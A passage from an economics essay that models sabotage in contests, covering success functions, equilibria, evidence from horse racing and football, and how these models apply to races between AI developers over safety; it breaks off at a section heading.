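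Suppose competitor i leads j under the ratio form, and hold both effective efforts fixed while r rises. Write L for ln(b_i/b_j), so that the odds are e^{rL}. A unit of the weaker side's effective effort is worth r p_i(1 − p_i)/b_j, whether the weaker side adds it or the stronger side destroys it. In terms of L, the numerator is

$$r\,p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{r}{e^{rL} + 2 + e^{-rL}}$$

The numerator grows in proportion to r and the denominator eventually grows exponentially, so the return rises and then falls as r increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives rL·tanh(rL/2) = 1, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, so the return peaks at rL ≈ 1.54. At the peak, the stronger side wins with probability 0.82, whatever the size of its lead. The peak is at an r of about 8.5 for a 20 percent lead, 2.2 for a twofold lead and 0.96 for a fivefold lead.

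The table gives the value of one unit of the weaker side's effective effort, in percentage points, when the weaker side has 100.

| Decisiveness r | 120 against 100 | 200 against 100 | 500 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 8.5 | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value of a unit of the stronger side's effort is smaller by a factor of 1.2, 2 or 5 and peaks at the same r. As the contest becomes more decisive, the returns to effort and sabotage therefore rise together and then fall together.

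The logistic form behaves the same way, with k times the gap in place of rL, so a gap of 20 gives a peak at k ≈ 0.077. In the linear form the return rises with k until the gap makes victory certain (at k = 0.025 for a gap of 20) and then drops to zero. For normally distributed luck, the return is the density of net luck at the gap d. If net luck has standard deviation τ = σ√2, that density is

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2\tau^2)}$$

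and it is largest when τ = d, that is, when the spread of net luck equals the gap. The stronger side then wins with probability 0.84.

### When efforts adjust

These statements apply to incentives at a given gap, but competitors may change the gap by responding to those incentives. In one common model, used in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* (Brown and Chowdhury, 2016), there are two competitors, and each one's performance is a fixed ability plus effort and luck, minus the rival's sabotage. If both value the prize equally, they face the same density g(d), so they choose the same effort and sabotage, and the expected gap stays equal to the difference in ability.

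With the quadratic costs used earlier (V = 100, θ = 1, c_x = 1 and c_s = 4), each competitor's effort is four times its sabotage, which is as follows.

| Difference in ability | Spread of net luck 20 | Spread 10 | Spread 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Sabotage falls down each column as the gap in ability widens, which is the closeness effect. Along the rows, less luck means more sabotage between equals and less between competitors far apart in ability.

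The ratio form gives a similar result when sabotage scales output down. Suppose unit costs are constant and the weaker competitor pays more for each unit of effort. Both still spend r p(1 − p)V on effort, so the ratio of their efforts is the inverse of the ratio of their costs at every r. Both also choose the same sabotage, given by

$$1+\theta s = \frac{\theta r V\,p(1-p)}{c_s}$$

With V = 100, θ = 1 and c_s = 5, equal competitors choose sabotage of 0.25, 1.5 and 4 at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If one has a twentyfold cost advantage, sabotage is 0.09, 0.49 and 0. Liu and colleagues likewise find that sabotage is strongest when the two competitors' productivities are close. A twentyfold advantage is extreme, but with a small one sabotage doesn't fall as r rises. Even without sabotage, the weaker side would expect a loss before r was high enough to reach the peak unless the cost advantage were at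 least about 3.6-fold.

Additive sabotage with a constant cost of effort is an exception. By the rival-cost condition, each side's sabotage depends on what repairs cost the other, not on the gap between them. If effort costs the weaker side 2 per unit and the stronger side 1, Klunover's sabotage cost of s³/12 implies that the stronger side sabotages 2.83 and the weaker side 2, even though the stronger side is ahead. Evidence for a closeness effect therefore counts against that model.

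### Horse races and football matches

In a handicap race, better horses carry more weight so that all the runners have a similar chance. Brown and Chowdhury compared handicaps with ordinary races, using 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, of which 60 percent were handicaps. They counted interference, such as forcing another horse off its line, as sabotage if the stewards found a jockey guilty of it. There were 1,099 cases among 183,046 runs. The rate was 0.46 percent of runners in ordinary races and 0.68 percent in handicaps.

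The odds of sabotage were 1.57 times as high in handicaps, after controlling for distance, prize money, the number of runners and each horse's chances. Comparing rides by the same jockey reduces this ratio to about 1.47. An earlier version of the study, which Amegashie summarises, used 9,646 races from 2010 and also found higher odds of sabotage in handicaps. Stewards upheld 847 of the 2,564 allegations of interference in that sample. Rosenberg reports the same pattern in British races from 2019 in a seminar abstract.

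Handicaps might differ from ordinary races in ways other than closeness, so Brown and Chowdhury also measured closeness directly, as the spread of the runners' winning chances implied by the betting odds. When that spread was wider by 0.1, the odds of sabotage were about a quarter lower. This held among handicaps alone and among ordinary races alone. Controlling for the spread reduced the handicap effect from 1.57 to 1.39, so closeness, measured this way, accounts for part of the difference between handicaps and ordinary races.

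Sabotage also seems to have helped the guilty jockeys, who finished 1.43 places higher, on average, than the betting market expected, even though the stewards occasionally demoted them afterwards.

It is unclear how much of this is sabotage. In the paper's own example of a guilty verdict, the jockey was guilty of careless riding because he let his horse drift to the right. Brown and Chowdhury exclude interference that the stewards ruled accidental, but careless riding isn't deliberate sabotage. Horses that run close together also collide more easily, and Brown and Chowdhury acknowledge that stewards may watch close races more carefully. Either explanation would produce more guilty verdicts in close races without any change in jockeys' incentives.

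Football allows a test within a single match, because the gap between the teams changes as they score. In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) studied the Spanish league's move to three points for a win. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta had studied the same change using mostly lesser fouls, but del Corral and his coauthors looked at sendings-off, which leave a team a player short. They compared adjacent seasons, 1994/95 and 1995/96, to avoid a 1998 change in the rules on tackling.

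Sendings-off rose from 0.39 to 0.45 per match, and the increase came from teams that were not behind.

| State of the match for the offending team | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Drawing | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Their model of 151,200 team-minutes also tests the effect of a close score. In the second season, each extra goal a team led by lowered its risk of a sending-off in a given minute by 0.017 percentage points, and each extra goal it trailed by lowered that risk by 0.021 points. These effects are small in absolute terms because sendings-off are rare, but they equal roughly 7 to 9 percent of the average risk, which is about 0.23 percent per team-minute.

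Both studies support the closeness effect, but neither measures decisiveness. How close the odds are depends on both the gap between rivals and how strongly the contest rewards that gap. A favourite with a 54.5 percent chance of winning could have a 20 percent lead in effective effort at r = 1 or a 4.7 percent lead at r = 4. The odds are the same in both races, but a unit of sabotage is worth about four times as much in the more decisive one. Handicapping narrows the gap in ability without changing the role of luck, while the football reform changed the prize.

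In these data, the time left in a match is the closest thing to a change in decisiveness. With ten minutes left, there is little time for luck to overturn a lead, so a goal is worth more than at the start. Del Corral and colleagues find more sendings-off late in matches, and more so after the reform. However, 56 percent of the sendings-off followed a second yellow card, and yellow cards build up over a match whatever the incentives are.

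### Many equal rivals

With more than two competitors, bystanders take part of what the victim of sabotage loses. The size of that part follows from symmetry alone. Let n equal competitors have equal effective efforts, and let α be the rise in a competitor's chance of winning when its own effective effort rises by one unit. If competitor j loses a unit, its chance falls by α. The chances must still sum to one, so the other n − 1 competitors share α between them, and since they are identical they share it equally:

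$$-\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_j} = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_i}$$

The return to destroying a unit of one rival's output is thus 1/(n − 1) of the return to producing a unit. The argument uses no formula for p, so it holds for the ratio, difference and noise-based forms at any level of decisiveness. (It does require that somebody always wins.)

Konrad named this spillover the dispersion effect, and it is why he found sabotage mainly in small contests. Amegashie explains that it can also overturn the standard result that extra competitors raise total spending in a rent-seeking contest, because a new entrant adds its own effort but weakens everyone's incentive to sabotage.

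The rival-cost condition changes accordingly. With additive sabotage and a constant unit cost of effort, a competitor's sabotage satisfies

$$c_s'(s) = \frac{\theta\,c_x}{n-1}$$

The effect of adding rivals depends on how the cost of sabotage is spread over targets. In Klunover's example, θ and c_x are 1 and the marginal cost of sabotage is s²/4. If that cost depends on a competitor's total sabotage against everyone, that total is 2/√(n − 1), which falls from 2 with two competitors to 1.41 with three and 1 with five. Such a cost is reasonable when sabotage is limited by the saboteur's time or by the chance of being caught at all.

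If the cost of sabotage is instead s³/12 for each target separately, a competitor commits 2/√(n − 1) units against each rival, for a total of 2√(n − 1). That is 2, 2.83 and 4 units with two, three and five competitors. The total rises because the first units of sabotage against each new rival have a low marginal cost. Spreading rumours about different firms to different customers might work like this. With five competitors, Klunover's prize of 80 is too small for this outcome to be an equilibrium, because each competitor would expect a loss. The prize would have to exceed about 108.

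Sabotage falls most sharply with the number of competitors when it is multiplicative and has a constant unit cost, c_s. Under the ratio form with n equal competitors, the first unit of sabotage against one rival is worth θrV/n², so nobody sabotages unless rV is greater than n²c_s/θ. Suppose that V = 100, r = 1, θ = 1 and c_s = 5, and that damage from several attackers adds up before it scales down the victim's output. Each competitor's total sabotage is then 4 with two competitors, 1.22 with three, 0.25 with four and zero with five.

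Brown and Chowdhury's regressions include the number of runners, which gives a rough check on whether more rivals weaken the incentive to sabotage. In ordinary races, each extra horse lowered the odds that a given jockey committed sabotage by about 5 percent. There was no clear effect in handicaps or in the full sample. Bigger fields also bring more crowding and collisions, which could mask a weaker incentive.

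### Choosing which rival to sabotage

The factor 1/(n − 1) is an average over equal rivals. If rivals differ, a saboteur has to choose among them, and decisiveness affects the choice. Under the ratio form the return to taking a unit off rival j is r p_i p_j/b_j. Comparing two possible targets, j and k, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i/\partial b_j}{\partial p_i/\partial b_k} = \left(\frac{b_j}{b_k}\right)^{r-1}$$

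When r = 1, destroying a unit of effective effort brings the same return whichever rival loses it. When r is below 1, the weaker rival is the better target, and when r is above 1, the stronger one is. Suppose three laboratories have effective efforts of 120, 100 and 80. The table shows the middle laboratory's returns from sabotaging each rival, in percentage points per unit destroyed.

| Decisiveness r | Add a unit of its own | Take one off the leader | Take one off the weakest |
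|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 8.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

At r = 8.5, cutting the leader's effort by one unit is worth 21 times as much to the middle laboratory as cutting the effort of the weakest, which has less than a 3 percent chance of winning. Sabotage also becomes more valuable relative to productive effort as the contest becomes more decisive, with attacking the leader worth half as much as productive effort at r = 1 and four-fifths as much at r = 8.5. Because the weakest laboratory has so little chance, nearly all of the winning probability the leader loses goes to the middle laboratory, and little spills over to third parties. A large number of competitors therefore protects less against sabotage if only two of them have a realistic chance of winning.

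Under the logistic form, the gain from sabotaging rival j relative to rival h is e^{k(b_j − b_h)}, so the stronger rival is always the better target, and more so as k rises. The same holds under the ratio form if sabotage scales output down, since the relative gain is then (b_j/b_h)^r.

Münster proves a similar result for additive luck, provided its distribution is log-concave, as the normal and most other common distributions are. To win, a contestant must outperform every rival. A contestant who sabotages a weak rival usually still loses to the strong one, while one who sabotages the strong rival has probably beaten the weak one already.

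From this he predicts that in an equilibrium where everyone sabotages everyone, all n competitors win with probability 1/n, however much they differ in ability. He assumes that there are at least three competitors who know each other's abilities, that sabotage subtracts from output, and that each competitor's cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount they do. If one rival were more likely to win than another, every saboteur could gain at no extra cost by moving a unit of sabotage from the less likely winner to the more likely one, so the contest would not be in equilibrium.

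In an example with Münster's quadratic costs, two able workers and one weaker worker, whose costs are twice as high, compete for a prize of 1,000. Luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 23.5.

| | Effort | Sabotage committed | Sabotage suffered | Effective effort | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each able worker | 12 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 243 |
| Weaker worker | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 288 |

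Without sabotage, the able workers would each win with a probability of about 0.37 and the weaker one with a probability of 0.26. With sabotage, each has a one in three chance, and the weaker worker does best because she puts in the least effort. Münster concludes that the most able people may stay out of such a contest, leaving the prize to somebody less able.

In this example, the workers' chances of winning are equal only if the weaker worker's costs are at most 2.5 times the others'. Above that ratio, no one gains from sabotaging her, and the able workers have better chances than she does, though sabotage still narrows the difference. Chances are also unequal if some people are easier to harm than others, because the easier victims win less often. Finally, the argument requires the strongest rival to be the best target, which under the ratio form with additive sabotage is true only when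 r is above 1. In Tullock's standard case, r = 1, saboteurs have no reason to single out the strongest rival.

The prize structure also affects whom contestants sabotage. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, study three contestants with additive luck. With a single prize, each gains most from sabotaging the favourite. If the top two receive equal prizes and the last receives nothing, contestants compete to avoid finishing last, and under a mild condition on luck they gain more from sabotaging the weaker opponent. Rewarding more than one contestant can therefore protect the strongest from sabotage.

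Laboratory evidence fits the idea that strong competitors are the main targets. Amegashie describes an experiment by Harbring and colleagues (2007) in which high-ability contestants sabotaged each other more than they sabotaged low-ability ones. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a model of an online design contest. With a $5,000 prize, ten strong entrants and thirty weak ones, there is an equilibrium in which the strong entrants sabotage each other and the weak ones sabotage nobody. This equilibrium holds when an act of sabotage costs between 6 and 23 cents, which suggests that sabotage has to be very cheap to occur in a large field.

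Sport provides less evidence about whom contestants sabotage, because many contests have only two sides. In the judo fights that Balafoutas and colleagues studied, weaker fighters were more likely to use sabotage and stronger fighters more likely to suffer it, but in a two-person fight the second finding follows from the first. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019), a study of European football, also finds more sabotage by teams of lower ability. In horse racing, runners with better chances interfered more often, so the evidence on who commits sabotage is mixed.

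## Highly decisive contests and the breakdown of equilibrium

Under the ratio form, two equal competitors who cannot sabotage each other each spend rV/4 on effort and win half the time. A higher r makes both spend more and improves neither's odds, so each expects

$$\frac{V}{2} - \frac{rV}{4} = \frac{V(2-r)}{4}$$

When two contestants follow the first-order conditions, each one's expected payoff is zero at r = 2 and negative above it. With a prize of 100 and r = 3, the conditions give spending of 75 each, so the two would spend 150 in total and each would expect to lose 25.

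When r exceeds 2, two equal competitors would both lose by choosing the symmetric solution, so either would rather spend nothing. The other would then cut its own spending to a token amount, and the first could return and win with little effort. No pair of fixed efforts is stable, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. The first-order conditions don't reveal this problem because the symmetric solution is better than any small change in effort at every r, even when dropping to zero would be better still. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* puts the limit on r for n equal competitors at n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five.

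Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that competitors instead use mixed strategies, meaning that each picks its spending at random, with probabilities that leave the rival indifferent among the amounts it uses. Suppose r = 3, the prize is 3 and spending comes in whole units. In equilibrium, each competitor spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Each of these choices has an expected payoff of 3/14, or about 0.21.

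Expected total spending cannot exceed the prize in any equilibrium, because each competitor can guarantee itself a payoff of at least zero by staying out. When competitors can spend any amount, the two equal rivals together spend the whole prize on average, though they can spend more than the prize in a particular contest.

An experiment by Millner and Pratt (1989) had seemed to contradict the theory. They had people compete for 8 dollars at r = 3 and expected each to spend 6 dollars, as the first-order conditions imply, but the average was 3.34. Baye and colleagues point out that the correct prediction is about 3.9, and suspect that participants spent significantly less because of risk aversion. The test is imperfect, since participants could add to their spending over a short period instead of choosing once.

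### How sabotage lowers the limit

Competitors who also pay for sabotage reach the point of dropping out sooner. In the additive example with a prize of 80, each competitor pays 2 to repair damage and 0.67 for its own sabotage, whatever the value of r. The condition for staying in is

$$40 - 20r - 2.67 \ge 0$$

so r can be at most about 1.87. The cost of sabotage does not grow with the prize, so a prize of 160 raises the limit to 1.93.

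With multiplicative sabotage and constant unit costs, the expected payoff was (1 − r)V/2 + c_s/θ. It is non-negative if

$$r \le 1 + \frac{2c_s}{\theta V}$$

With V = 100, c_s = 5 and θ = 1, the limit is 1.1. A bigger prize now lowers the limit, to 1.05 at V = 200, because sabotage grows with the prize. The limit approaches 1 because this kind of sabotage gives competitors the same marginal incentives as a contest with exponent 2r, which breaks down when 2r is about 2. If sabotage costs 50 per unit, the limit is 2 again because nobody sabotages. In both examples, the equilibrium ends where the two competitors' combined spending on effort and sabotage equals the prize.

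Noise-based contests have a similar limit. With normally distributed luck, quadratic costs and a prize of 100, equal effort by both sides stops being stable when the standard deviation of net luck falls below about 4.0. If competitors can also reduce each other's output, with c_x = 1, c_s = 4 and θ = 1, the threshold rises to about 4.5. Below these thresholds, a competitor can do better by making very little effort and hoping for luck.

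### The all-pay auction

In the all-pay auction, the limit of all three families, the competitor with the higher effective effort wins with certainty. Suppose for now that sabotage is impossible and effort costs 1 per unit. No pure-strategy equilibrium exists, because a competitor can beat a known effort by exerting slightly more, and a competitor who expects to lose should exert no effort.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) characterise the mixed strategies in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger competitor and 80 to the weaker.

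- The stronger competitor picks its effort evenly from the range 0 to 80. If the weaker one spends x, it wins with probability x/80, which is worth x to it. That is exactly what it paid, so it expects zero.
- The weaker competitor stays out with probability 0.2 and otherwise also picks evenly from 0 to 80. If the stronger one spends x, it wins with probability 0.2 + x/100, which is worth 20 + x. After paying x, it keeps 20.

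The stronger competitor's expected gain equals V₁ − V₂, the difference between the two competitors' valuations of the prize, and the weaker one's is zero. If V₁ = 100 and V₂ = 80, the stronger competitor wins 60 percent of the time, and the two together spend 72 on average. If both valued the prize at 100, they would together spend 100 on average, and each would expect to gain nothing.

An advantage in ability has the same effect, since a higher unit cost of effort works like a smaller prize.

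### Sabotage before the contest

Suppose that competitors can sabotage each other first, that each then sees the result, and that an all-pay auction follows. As in the cost-raising model, let each unit of sabotage add θ times the original amount to the rival's unit cost of effort. If the two start out equal, competitor i expects

$$\pi_i = V\cdot\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{1+\theta s_j}{1+\theta s_i}\right\} - c_s s_i$$

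Sabotage is worthwhile for i only if it creates or widens an advantage. If it leaves i behind or level, i bears the cost c_s s_i and gains nothing. When r = 1, by contrast, both contestants could gain at the margin from their own sabotage while remaining level.

With V = 100, θ = 1 and c_s = 5, a competitor whose rival does not sabotage would choose s = 3.47. This costs 17.4, raises the rival's unit cost to almost four and a half times its original level, and leaves an expected payoff of 60.3. But the rival would then do best to choose s = 8.46, for a payoff of 10.4. The first competitor's best response is to stop sabotaging, which lets the second cut back to 3.47. Equal rivals therefore have no stable level of sabotage and must randomise over sabotage as well.

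A large enough initial cost advantage removes the cycle. If the weaker side's unit cost is at least about 1.52 times the stronger side's before any sabotage, the weaker side cannot profitably overtake, and only the stronger side sabotages. When the weaker side's initial cost is twice as high, the stronger side chooses s = 2.16 and raises its expected payoff from 50 to 73.4. The stronger side sabotages less as its initial advantage grows, because it has less of the prize left to gain.

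### Sabotaging a future rival

*Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2007) studies this kind of incentive in a knockout tournament. Four players value the prize at V₁ > V₂ > V₃ > V₄, and everyone knows these values. The two semi-finals and the final are all-pay auctions. Before the semi-finals, each player can spend money to help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which reduces the chance of meeting the stronger one in the final. The help wears off before the final, and nobody can sabotage a current opponent. Both finalists receive a tiny payment, without which some players would have no reason to compete in the semi-finals.

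Suppose player 1 meets player 3 in one semi-final and player 2 meets player 4 in the other. If V₁ − V₂ is at least as large as V₂ − V₃, there is an equilibrium in which only player 1, the strongest, sabotages, by helping player 4. Player 1's advantage over player 3 in the semi-final is

$$(V_1 - V_2) + q\,(V_2 - V_3)$$

where q is the probability that player 4 beats player 2. Helping player 4 raises q and so widens the advantage. Player 3 would also like to meet player 4 in the final, but gains less from it.

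When the four values are equally spaced, this is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. With values of 100, 80, 60 and 40, player 1 spends 5 on helping player 4, who then beats player 2 with probability 0.71. Player 1's expected payoff is 29.1, compared with 20 if sabotage were impossible, and player 2's is zero. The semi-finals become more intense, but the final becomes less so, and total productive effort falls.

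The result depends on the semi-final pairings. If players 1 and 2 meet in one semi-final and players 3 and 4 in the other, nobody sabotages. A weaker opponent in the final would benefit players 1 and 2 equally, so the difference between their values of reaching the final would stay at V₁ − V₂ whatever player 1 did. Player 1's expected payoff in the semi-final, an all-pay auction, depends only on that difference. If player 1 meets player 4, and player 2 meets player 3, Amegashie and Runkel rule out pure-strategy equilibria in which nobody sabotages or only player 1 does, but they do not find the equilibrium.

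### How much luck these results survive

Few real contests are perfectly decisive, so it matters whether the all-pay results hold approximately when some luck remains. Che and Gale studied this using the linear difference form, in which luck is uniform and the win probability has slope k. If effort has a constant unit cost of 1, nobody spends anything when the prize is worth no more than 1/k to either side. When it is worth more than 1/k to both, they randomise over a few separate amounts.

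For example, let k = 0.01 and let both contestants value the prize at 150. In equilibrium, each spends nothing with probability 1/3 and 75 with probability 2/3. Each expects a payoff of 25, which is less than the 75 each would get if neither spent anything, but more than the zero each would expect in an all-pay auction.

Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, extends the analysis to smoothly distributed luck, including the logistic and normal forms. With a constant unit cost, at most one side spends anything in a pure-strategy equilibrium. When luck matters less, there can be an equilibrium he calls insurgency, in which the stronger side commits a fixed amount and the weaker side randomises between doing nothing and outspending it. With still less luck, both sides may randomise. As luck vanishes, the stronger side's payoff approaches V₁ − V₂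 and the weaker side's approaches zero. Competitors need not calculate the equilibrium to approach it, because Ewerhart proves that if each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's past behaviour, the frequencies of their choices converge to the equilibrium.

*A nested contest* (Amegashie, 2012) combines the two extremes. With probability λ the prize goes to the competitor with the higher effort, and with probability 1 − λ it is decided by a lottery that uses the ratio form with r = 1. When competitors are equal, any positive λ eliminates the pure-strategy equilibrium. For example, at a tie with λ = 0.01 and a prize of 100, a penny of extra effort brings an expected gain of about 0.50.

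Unequal competitors can tolerate a little more. A pure-strategy equilibrium exists as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{(V_1-V_2)^2}{3V_1^2 + 2V_1V_2 + 3V_2^2}$$

which is always less than 1/3. With values of 100 and 50 the limit is about 0.05. Once λ reaches 0.25, an equilibrium exists with the same expected payoffs as the all-pay auction, even though a lottery still decides up to three-quarters of the time. If one side values the prize about ten times as much as the other, both kinds of equilibrium can exist at the same λ, and the weaker side prefers the pure one.

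The ratio form can also produce the payoffs of an all-pay auction when r is finite but above 2. Amegashie uses a result from Alcalde and Dahm (2010) on contests in which equal rivals expect zero, as they do for r above 2. In one equilibrium for unequal rivals, both play as if the prize were worth V₂, except that the weaker one stays out with probability 1 − V₂/V₁. The weaker side still expects zero, and the stronger side gains V₁ − V₂. If competitors play this equilibrium, they therefore have the same incentives to sabotage each other before the contest as they would before an all-pay auction.

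### Finishing off a rival

A rival left with no effective effort always loses under the ratio form but keeps some chance under the logistic form. How much is it worth to take one more unit from a rival that is already nearly destroyed? From the log odds, the return under the ratio form is

$$-\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_j} = \frac{r\,b_i^{\,r}\,b_j^{\,r-1}}{(b_i^{\,r}+b_j^{\,r})^2} \;\approx\; \frac{r\,b_j^{\,r-1}}{b_i^{\,r}} \quad\text{when } b_j \text{ is small}$$

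As the rival's effective effort b_j falls to zero, the return to destroying another unit of it grows without limit if r is below 1, approaches 1/b_i if r = 1, and falls to zero if r is above 1. The table gives this return in percentage points per unit destroyed when the attacker's own effective effort, b_i, is 100.

| Rival's remaining effort | Ratio, r = 0.5 | Ratio, r = 1 | Ratio, r = 2 | Logistic, k = 0.02 |
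|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4.13 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Destroying all of an equal rival's output raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent at any positive r. When r = 0.5, destroying the first half adds only 9 percentage points and destroying the rest adds 41. When r = 4, destroying the first half adds 44. A saboteur in a highly decisive contest can therefore get most of the gain by destroying only part of the rival's output, whereas partial damage achieves little when r is below 1.

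The table holds the attacker's effort fixed. An attacker who can reduce its own effort as the rival weakens has a reason to finish the job even when r is above 1, since it can keep the same odds for less money. Take additive sabotage with constant unit costs. Destroying everything is unprofitable for both sides only if

$$c_s \ge \theta c_x\left(1 + \frac{2}{r}\right)$$

When θ and c_x both equal 1, as in the earlier example, the minimum cost falls from 3 at r = 1 to 2 at r = 2.

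When the marginal cost of sabotage rises with the amount of sabotage, a knockout, which destroys all of a rival's effort, is worthwhile only if that effort is small. Klunover checks for knockouts in his example with a prize of 80 and r = 1, where they cost far too much. But at r = 0.2, each competitor's productive effort is only 6, and destroying it all costs 18. The attacker would expect a payoff of about 60 instead of 33. In this example the pure-strategy equilibrium exists only for r between about 0.31 and 1.87, so it can fail when the contest is too random as well as when it is too decisive.

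The two forms also become more alike as decisiveness increases. Against an effort of 100, a rival with no effective effort left wins 12 percent of the time at k = 0.02, but only 0.7 percent at k = 0.05.

### Effort and sabotage at the same time

If competitors choose effort and sabotage simultaneously and somebody always wins, their total expected spending on both cannot exceed the prize, however decisive the contest is. This is because each competitor can stay out and expect at least zero.

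For two competitors with the same costs, the all-pay limit has a simple solution when sabotage is multiplicative. Competitor i has the higher effective effort exactly when x_i(1 + θs_i) is greater than x_j(1 + θs_j). Each chooses the cheapest mix of effort and sabotage for any given product, so whoever spends more in total wins. The contest is then an ordinary all-pay auction in total spending, M, which each competitor picks evenly from 0 to V. Below c_s/θ, all of M goes to effort. Above it, the split is

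$$c_x x = \frac{M + c_s/\theta}{2} \qquad\qquad c_s s = \frac{M - c_s/\theta}{2}$$

With V = 100, c_x = 1, c_s = 5 and θ = 1, the results compare with the pure-strategy equilibria as follows.

| | Spending on effort | Spending on sabotage | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| r = 1.1 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| All-pay auction, on average | 27.4 | 22.6 | 0 |

Once a contest is decisive enough that the pure-strategy equilibrium fails, making it perfectly decisive, as in an all-pay auction, hardly changes average spending or its split between effort and sabotage. Banning sabotage in the all-pay auction would nearly double each competitor's average effort, to 50, but their expected payoff would still be zero. At r = 1, by contrast, effort is 25 with or without sabotage.

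Additive sabotage works in much the same way, because x_i − θs_j exceeds x_j − θs_i exactly when x_i + θs_i exceeds x_j + θs_j. In Klunover's example, each competitor spends 40 on average, of which only 0.66 goes to sabotage, an even smaller share than at r = 1.5. This solution is exact only if output can fall below zero. Otherwise, both competitors may have zero output, but this would happen in only about one contest in a thousand, so the correction should be small.

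The method fails when additive sabotage has a constant unit cost below θc_x. It would then imply that both sides spend only on sabotage, which cannot be right if output has a floor at zero. It also fails when one side can sabotage at a lower unit cost than the other, since the bigger spender may lose, and with three or more competitors, since damaging one rival does not help against the rest. For multiplicative sabotage with r between 1.1 and the all-pay limit, the bound on spending holds, but the conversion to total spending does not give the mixed strategies. Even for contests without sabotage, Baye and colleagues proved that a mixed equilibrium exists for every r above 2 but left an explicit formula for finite r to later work.

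## The success functions that models of AI races assume

No formal AI race model described here lets a competitor sabotage another. Competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, or when to stop developing. Cutting safety is a form of productive effort that raises the risk of disaster. Each model still has a rule that turns capability into winnings, so one can work out what sabotage would be worth to a competitor.

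### The highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level q between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score is certain to win. The winner avoids disaster with probability q. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that every team gets 0 in a disaster, whether it won or lost.

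For given scores, this rule is as decisive as the all-pay auction. But a losing team is no worse off for having cut its safety, because only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

What the teams know about capability determines how decisive the race is in practice. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and each capability is a random draw between 0 and μ. Differences in capability then work like luck, and the model becomes a noise-based contest with a spread set by μ. In equilibrium every team chooses

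$$q = \frac{\mu}{n\,e}$$

as long as this is below 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. A smaller μ makes cutting safety a more reliable way to win, so teams cut more of it.

Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of its one rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety q, the rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than q − Δ, which is worth about q − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)q to the rival, so the leader prevents overtaking by keeping q no higher than Δ/e. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so average safety is also 1/3, compared with 1/2 when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore conclude that information about rivals can increase the danger.

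If sabotage is added to the public version, a little of it hurts the saboteur, because it makes the race closer and therefore more dangerous without giving the saboteur any chance of winning. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the rival's expected payoff is 0.2. If the rival's sabotage halves the lead, the leader cuts safety to 0.2 and the rival's expected payoff falls to 0.1. To gain, the rival has to destroy more than 0.3 of the leader's capability and take the lead itself. Under a smoother success function, even a little sabotage would give the rival some chance of winning.

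### Market shares and a prize for finishing

In another group of models, teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams need a fixed number of rounds to reach their goal. Each round, they share the AI market's income in proportion to their speed, which is the ratio form with r = 1. Finishing also earns a large prize, which two safe teams split if they finish together.

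A market share proportional to speed and a final prize for finishing first give very different incentives for sabotage. Suppose one team moves at speed 1 and the other at speed 2. Slowing the faster team to 1.5 raises the slower team's market share from 33 to 40 percent, but the slower team still finishes last. Sabotage helps a team win the final prize only if it changes the order of finishing.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a related two-company game with no fixed finishing line. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine on average. Unsafe development earns a company more in every round but adds to its risk of losing everything it has won. Only the unsafe company suffers that loss, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model ruins everyone.

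### A logistic race between two states

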